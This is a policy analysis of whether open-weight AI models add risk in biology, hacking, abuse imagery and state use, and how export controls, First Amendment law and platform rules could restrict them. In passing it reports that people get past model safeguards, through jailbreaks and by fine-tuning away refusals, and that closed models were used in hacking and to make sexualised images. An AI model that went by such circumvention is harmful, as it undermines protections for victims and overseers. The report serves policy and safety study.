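The largest public laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) described it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' misuse filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

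The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

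Computer-based trials found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of four tests. The study was small, with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones, and participants knew whether they had AI.

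One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Wrong advice from the models was another cause, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio who reread the transcripts. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at one task that begins with planning on a computer. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI had a workable plan by their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 made the right choices and that most of them then failed at the lab work. The researchers say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the transcripts.

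That is a reason to expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift, but nobody has yet published one with 2026 models. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide new information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are supposed to matter for real-world risk. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them, so benchmarks can't replace a trial.

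Trials are slow. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones in less time than that. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, anyone could already download a model with about the same general ability as Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants had used.

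In these studies, how AI compares with older technology, the comparison the NTIA made, depends on the task. AI helps novices a great deal with written problems and perhaps a little with laboratory work. The studies provide less evidence about open weights, since neither trial compared open-weight models with closed ones. Zhang and colleagues' study offers some indirect evidence, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If it was that easy to get such information from closed models, open weights added less risk in 2025 than their critics feared. Open weights would add more risk if developers of closed models improved their safeguards, because people who lost access could turn to an open-weight model.

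### Where biology falls in the NTIA's template

Published results partly answer one of the two questions in the NTIA's grid, how much training a person needs, but they provide almost no answer to the other, how hard the materials are to get.

The Active Site results don't support placing biology in the template's training columns for an average person or a hobbyist. Four of the 77 novices who had AI completed the core tasks, but about as many succeeded without it, the tasks were separate exercises, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. The doctorate column is the cautious choice, partly because the template has no column for a weapon that AI doesn't enable anyone to make.

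The trial left out the difficulty of acquiring materials, which varies by ingredient. American law tightly controls the most dangerous pathogens, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed to gaps in the screening of DNA orders. The case could therefore belong in more than one row.

The table shows the policies the NTIA's grid would suggest under three readings of the evidence. "Models" means limiting certain models, both open and closed, "materials" means restricting supplies, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers adapt closed models.

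| Reading of the evidence | Column | Heavily regulated materials | Lightly regulated | No legal restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 laboratory results still hold | Doctorate | Do nothing | Do nothing | Materials |
| Newer models help people who have some scientific training | Master's degree | Do nothing | Models or materials | Models or materials |
| The gains on written problems carry over to the laboratory | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Models | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning |

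The evidence best supports the doctorate column of the NTIA's sample plan, with regulated materials, where the plan recommends doing nothing. Even without regulation, restricting models is never an option in that column. One column to the left, restriction is an option unless the materials are heavily regulated. The most valuable missing evidence is therefore about people with some training, but the published trials recruited novices. The real cases are more troubling on this point. Gounder reported that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported work on biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, and the scientists' intentions are a separate question.

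The grid also misses some of the ways AI could help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information, while organised groups can pool their skills to act on it, and insiders may already have access to what they need. These differences are not about education. The review also warns against comparing written test results directly with laboratory results, which is a reason to be careful with the table's last row.

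A supporter of monitoring can say that the trial was the evidence the NTIA had asked for, and that it found far less uplift than experts had predicted. Someone who favours earlier restrictions can answer that the trial was too small, that models have improved since, and that by the time a larger trial shows a danger, open-weight models will pose it too. An advocate of openness can argue that because people got information from closed models, the government should control materials, whichever model a criminal uses.

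The disagreement is partly about how much uplift would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 estimate of 1.4 is well below fivefold, and its upper limit of 2.62 is only about half of it. The forecasts are guesses about a rare event, but setting a threshold for action requires some such estimate, and the NTIA's template doesn't include one.

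### Hacking

The strongest evidence that open-weight models add to the risk of hacking comes from tests. In August 2025 gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack it tried when given no hints, but by September 2026 GLM-5.3 had come close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Few attackers could access Mythos Preview, so for most of them the realistic alternative to GLM-5.3 was a weaker closed model with its safeguards on.

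Evidence from the documented attacks is more mixed. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands. The team tentatively linked the malware to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosting service. A host can refuse such requests, so this attack depended less on private copies of the weights than it might seem. Alibaba had released the model in November 2024, after the NTIA's report and about eight months before this evidence of misuse appeared.

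Criminals also sell chatbots built on other companies' models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two that used the name WormGPT. It concluded that one ran on Mixtral, the open-weight model the NTIA had used as an example, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok. The sellers apparently did not need open weights to offer such a product.

The most ambitious known operations of 2025 used closed models. Anthropic reported in August that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers could have downloaded open-weight models but chose a closed one, probably because it was better.

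But Anthropic could describe these operations only because it runs the model and keeps records. Nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs a model on their own computer, so published cases will overstate the share of attacks that use closed models. Some apparent cases are also false alarms. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its own code, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

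By the NTIA's conditions, GLM-5.3 probably adds to what attackers can do, because it is better than earlier open-weight models and attackers can use it without the supervision that comes with a closed service. The low cost of its Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's tests also suggests an advantage over older methods, though skilled hackers have long done the same work by hand. To show added harm, investigators would need evidence that attackers used the model to do something they couldn't otherwise have done, but victims seldom learn which model an attacker used. Z.ai's vetted partners tested GLM-5.3 before the weights were public, but CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments afterwards.

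### Sexual abuse imagery

The NTIA's 2024 finding of added harm has held up, and the harm has spread from still images to video. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts said in mid-2025 that the videos appeared to come from freely available models that offenders had trained further. Tencent and Alibaba released capable open-weight video models in December 2024 and February 2025. Those dates are consistent with offenders using these models, but the count doesn't identify which model made each video.

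If the analysts are right, this is the clearest case of marginal risk under all of the NTIA's conditions, and the evidence emerged after the models were released. Editing software couldn't produce such videos cheaply, responsible closed services block them, and the open-weight image models already available were poor substitutes for a video model.

For images of adults, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, provides one of the few figures that directly concern open-weight models. It counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to depict particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. The download count measures access rather than use, since one person may download many variants and some people may never use them.

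The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives American reports of child abuse material, got about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. It told Bloomberg that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data collected for training AI. The increase is therefore weak evidence of what offenders made or which models they used.

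Closed models can also cause this harm on a large scale. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature within weeks, but the episode shows that a closed model is safer only if its owner chooses to limit misuse.

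The NTIA left image generators out of its inquiry partly because no open-weight model that makes images from text had more than 10 billion parameters. That changed two days after the NTIA published its report, when the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, which has 12 billion. Size alone no longer excludes the leading image and video models from the category the President had asked about, so the agency's strongest evidence of harm now applies to that category.

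### Use by states

The NTIA feared that rival states would adapt American open-weight models for military work, and a documented case already existed when it published its report. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, including some from the army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, published a paper about ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention that November. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it.

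ChatBIT shows that a state will use American weights, but not that it gained much from them. The researchers trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and Meta dismissed the underlying model as outdated. It also doesn't show whether they could have done the same with a Chinese model. That question matters much less now, because Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

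The hacking cases are more recent and concern states directly. The Russian-linked malware used a Chinese open-weight model, while the Chinese group used an American closed one. Both groups chose models that suited them, regardless of where the models came from or whether their weights were public. The evidence on state use is therefore weak on all three of the NTIA's comparisons, and in each case it came after the model was released.

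### The judgement of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared on 3 February 2026. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, the report's experts judged that safeguards were improving but still had significant limits, and that misuse of open-weight models was harder to prevent and trace. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to the press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

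This is evidence that open-weight and closed models differ, but it doesn't show by how much. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which is a reason not to exaggerate the difference. Open weights help a criminal with little skill more than an expert who can defeat a closed model's protections.

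The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first such attack as still to come. The lack of known disasters is reassuring about attacks large enough for everyone to notice, but because misuse is hard to trace, it is little evidence about fraud, theft and small intrusions.

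## Whether a restriction could still work

If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would need a law that lets them stop the next release. The NTIA wrote only that the government could act "through existing authorities or by working to establish new authorities". It mentioned the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress had replaced in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act. Export controls remain the most likely tool, since the government has already used them on AI models, but they have a large exemption for published material.

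### How export law treats publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls. A company needs a BIS licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share some of them with foreign nationals inside the United States. The controls don't cover unclassified software that its owner has "published". The regulation (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*) defines this as making the software available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough.

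Weights are still private just before a developer posts them, so it matters whether the exemption covers the act of posting. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) considered a scientist sending a paper to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no licence because the controls did not cover technology that the transaction itself made public. By that logic, a developer can avoid the controls by publishing the weights. A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, hasn't published them in this sense.

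The Commerce Department wrote the exemption for published material and has already narrowed it twice. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets certain conditions, and so do files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a gun. A third exception, for model weights above a stated level of capability, might take only a paragraph to write. It could also take effect quickly. The department's 2025 rule on AI models took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, and the department took comments afterwards. Most of the delay would come from deciding what to control.

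Under an export rule, the developer could still give the weights to American citizens, any of whom could leak them. Barring publication to Americans as well would probably require a new law.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, six months after the NTIA advised against restricting open weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, restricted exports of closed weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified this with dangers that the NTIA had also studied, including help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction and support for hacking. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It made exceptions for 18 allied countries and for American and allied companies that kept the weights in secure facilities elsewhere. BIS would by default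 deny licences for all other exports.

The rule excluded open-weight models of any size. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Each strong open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled. According to the National Law Review, models derived from open-weight ones were also exempt, unless their makers had done a lot of further training. The security conditions for foreign data centres ended with a clause, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), that nothing in them should prevent the "intentional publication" of weights.

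An American company that wanted to send its weights to one bank in Singapore would probably have failed to get a licence, but it could have published them for the whole world without one. Excluding published weights made sense if BIS wanted to stop rivals from obtaining secret models, since published models are no longer secret. It made less sense if BIS wanted to stop non-experts from building weapons, because publication increases that danger.

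The threshold would have been a poor fit for open-weight models anyway, since training Kimi K2.5 took only about a seventeenth as much computation as the threshold specified.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, took this to mean that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect. On that reading, the United States in 2026 had an unenforced control on closed weights and no control on open weights.

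In June 2026 the department used a faster tool, an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to a company to impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic received the letter on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, as Khawam explained in his article on export controls, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department later eased the order, according to Tech Policy Press.

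Lawyers disputed whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described the point as unsettled. Sending model weights abroad is much more clearly an export. A letter to a developer about to publish weights would therefore be easier to defend on that point, but published software is exempt, and the department would probably have to amend the exemption first. If it did so in advance, officials could stop a release within a day. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by statute.

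### Whether weights are speech

A developer whose release the government blocked could sue under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told the NTIA that weights, like compiled software, communicate information to a computer, and that people who publish them have a protected interest in doing so. The agency recorded the argument but took no position on it.

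The argument relies on a 1990s case, which Alan Rozenshtein recounted in the legal publication Lawfare in 2024. Export rules then covered encryption, and the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court held that the program's source code was speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court could decide again, so the appeals court left no binding precedent.

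Rozenshtein doubted that First Amendment protection for source code would extend to weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas, but nobody can read a trillion numbers as a message. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against releasing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, not what they express, and that courts have upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it.

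Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question. Salib (2024) argued that they are not protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user has conceived or endorsed most of what a chatbot writes. Salib accepted that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to tools that people use to speak. A Lawfare article that favours stronger protection predicted that courts would apply strict scrutiny to rules on language models, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, but a developer could argue that controls on materials would be less restrictive.

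*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposed that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start, because nobody knows whether courts will treat weights as speech. The usual model for these protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a judge and carry the burden of proof.

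A licensing system built this way might cover only models that pass a published test for a named ability, give officials 30 days to object, and require them to justify a refusal in court. It would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. MIRI's proposal that developers prove a release is safe would fit this system badly because it reverses the burden of proof. So would the 2026 order's classified threshold for hacking, because a company can't tell whether officials have applied a secret standard correctly. The NTIA's plan would be easier to defend because it sets thresholds in advance and requires evidence of harm before any restriction.

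### Where a rule could apply

Officials could try to enforce a restriction at several points between the developer and the person misusing the model.

| Who has to comply | What the rule would stop | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | A dangerous American model whose weights are still private | Models from other countries; stolen or leaked weights |
| Hosting platforms | Easy downloads, and searchable collections of altered versions | Foreign sites, BitTorrent and files people already have |
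| Cloud providers | Use of the largest models by people who must rent computers | Foreign clouds, privately owned hardware and smaller models |
| Government suppliers | Listed models in federal systems and contractors' products | Businesses with no federal customers; models that someone has renamed |
| Users | Open use by companies that obey the law | Private use on a person's own machine |

A restriction would work best before release, when the government has to deal with only one company, but foreign competition would weaken it. The 2025 rule claimed authority over closed weights trained anywhere in the world with controlled American chips, but Gibson Dunn noted that BIS had been issuing such claims faster than it could enforce them abroad. A Chinese developer that plans to publish its weights anyway has little to fear from losing an American licence.

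Hosting platforms can do more about altered versions than about the original models. Hugging Face could delete variants that people have trained to stop refusing requests, and similar sites could delete those made to depict particular women, while leaving the base models up. This would matter most for image models, since many of the people who misuse them depend on searchable sites. Requiring such deletions may be the best use of a platform rule, and the government wouldn't have to decide whether a base model is too dangerous to exist.

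Cloud companies matter because few people can run the biggest models on their own machines. In the 2025 rule, BIS warned cloud providers that they could be aiding an illegal export if they helped certain foreign companies train a controlled model, and told them to ask such customers about their plans. Providers could have a similar duty for customers who run listed open-weight models. But a general cloud provider doesn't normally see what runs on the computers it rents out, so in practice the duty would fall on companies that specialise in hosting models. It would also become less effective as models small enough for a home computer caught up with the biggest ones.

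Restricting users is the weakest option. A ban on possessing certain weights would require the police to search private disks, and would mostly burden researchers and businesses that meant no harm.

### What Washington did about Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, some administration officials suggested that they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. The proposal prompted much of the industry's campaign for open weights. Export controls are poorly suited to restricting Chinese models because they govern what leaves the United States, not what enters it.

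Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had taken no such step by mid-October. It also had not added Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons and still published GLM-5.3. A listing limits what Americans can sell to a company but doesn't stop the company from giving its models away.

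Controls on advanced chips are meant to prevent the models from being developed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) found evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open-weight models. Better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware.

Congress focused on government purchasing. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on those models, so an American company could lose its federal customers if its product contained one. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would have the Defense Department prohibit models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot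 and Alibaba, as well as any models substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Both were still proposals when Zhou wrote. The House chairmen recommended similar limits in November.

The clause on derivatives closes a loophole but is hard to enforce. A contractor would have to know where every model in its software came from, and a model distilled from Kimi K3 has no reliable mark of its origin.

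The Commerce Department has a broader power that rarely came up in the 2026 debate. Its programme on information and communications technology lets it prohibit transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar order could stop American companies from building products on Chinese models. But a free download hardly counts as a transaction, and the emergency-powers law behind the programme exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

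Companies have tried to slow Chinese developers by making distillation harder. In October Anthropic reported that it had limited users' ability to edit a conversation's history, cut the quotas of suspicious accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. It claimed to have reduced the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, suggested such defences could reduce the need for government action. If they work, they would lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models, giving officials more warning. But Anthropic warned that copying would move to services with weaker protection. Nobody has yet measured whether Chinese progress has slowed.

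### Measures that leave the weights alone

As the NTIA had argued, downstream controls work no matter which model a person used. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of dangerous pathogens and verify the customer's identity. The AI Action Plan called for requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders. A malicious person outside such an institution could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or split an order among several suppliers.

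Controls on something other than the model weights can also be badly designed. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argued in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export regulations written to keep biological weapons from spreading may be increasing the danger now that AI models have expert-level knowledge of biology.

For hacking, the equivalent is faster patching, which would defeat attacks like those GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's published fixes. Patching is slow because many hospitals and factories run equipment they can't update quickly.

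Sexual imagery is harder to address because the harm begins when someone makes and shares the picture. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. It limits the spread of these images but does nothing about those that people keep or send privately.

The NTIA was probably right that such measures often do more than restrictions on weights, particularly for biology. They help least when the model's output is itself the harm, and the evidence against open-weight models is strongest in those cases.

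### How much harm a restriction could prevent

The earlier calculation of whether to restrict now or monitor first used *e* for the share of harm that a restriction would prevent. The points above allow a rough estimate. Suppose that an American developer is about to publish a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model yet has, and that the government blocks it. The block helps until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, which takes *L* months. Without the block, the harm would continue at a steady rate for *T* months, until defenders had adapted. Some share *s* of the people who would misuse the model find another way in any case, such as jailbreaking a closed service. Then, as long as *L* is no greater than *T*,

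*e* = (1 − *s*) × *L* / *T*.

The table sets *s* at 30%, which is a guess, and uses lags from the recent estimates for closed and open-weight models.

| Time defenders need (*T*) | Equal foreign model already out | *L* = 4 months | *L* = 7 months | *L* = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0% | 23% | 41% | 58% |
| 24 months | 0% | 12% | 20% | 29% |

Most American releases in 2026 belonged in the first column, because Chinese developers led in open-weight models. The other columns would apply if an American company published something close to the best closed models. A specialised model such as Evo might go longer without a foreign rival, which would raise *e*, and a leak would lower it.

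In the earlier example, with $10 billion of expected harm and a ban costing $5 billion, an immediate ban would beat monitoring only in the 58% cell of this table, and only if the chance of a timely warning were below about 14%. A compulsory test before release, at the earlier cost of $0.5 billion, is easier to justify. If the test caught 60% of dangerous models and monitoring gave a timely warning half the time, the test would roughly pay for itself when *e* was 20%.

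The formula also shows that restrictions and downstream measures can support each other. If faster repairs cut *T* from 24 months to 12, a seven-month delay prevents 41% of the remaining harm instead of 20%. The delay is worth much less if defenders don't use it.

One reading of this is that the government should not restrict open weights. A contributor to Just Security who wrote about export controls predicted that limits on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective" and would reduce U.S. influence. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, said export controls might buy time but probably could not succeed when open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. On this reading, a restriction would burden the American developers who obey it while others downloaded Chinese models.

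The same facts also support an argument for restricting a model before release. Every later control can be evaded, so the government should act while a single company still holds the only copy and a restriction can't be evaded. If it waited for proof of harm, *e* would have fallen almost to zero for that model. This argument holds only for a model that is ahead of every foreign release, so officials would have to compare it with the best Chinese model before blocking it.

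The first Just Security article is closer to this position than its conclusion on export controls suggests. It recommends assessing the risk of each model and choosing how to release it based on that risk. If a model can't be recalled once it is published, someone has to assess its risk before publication.
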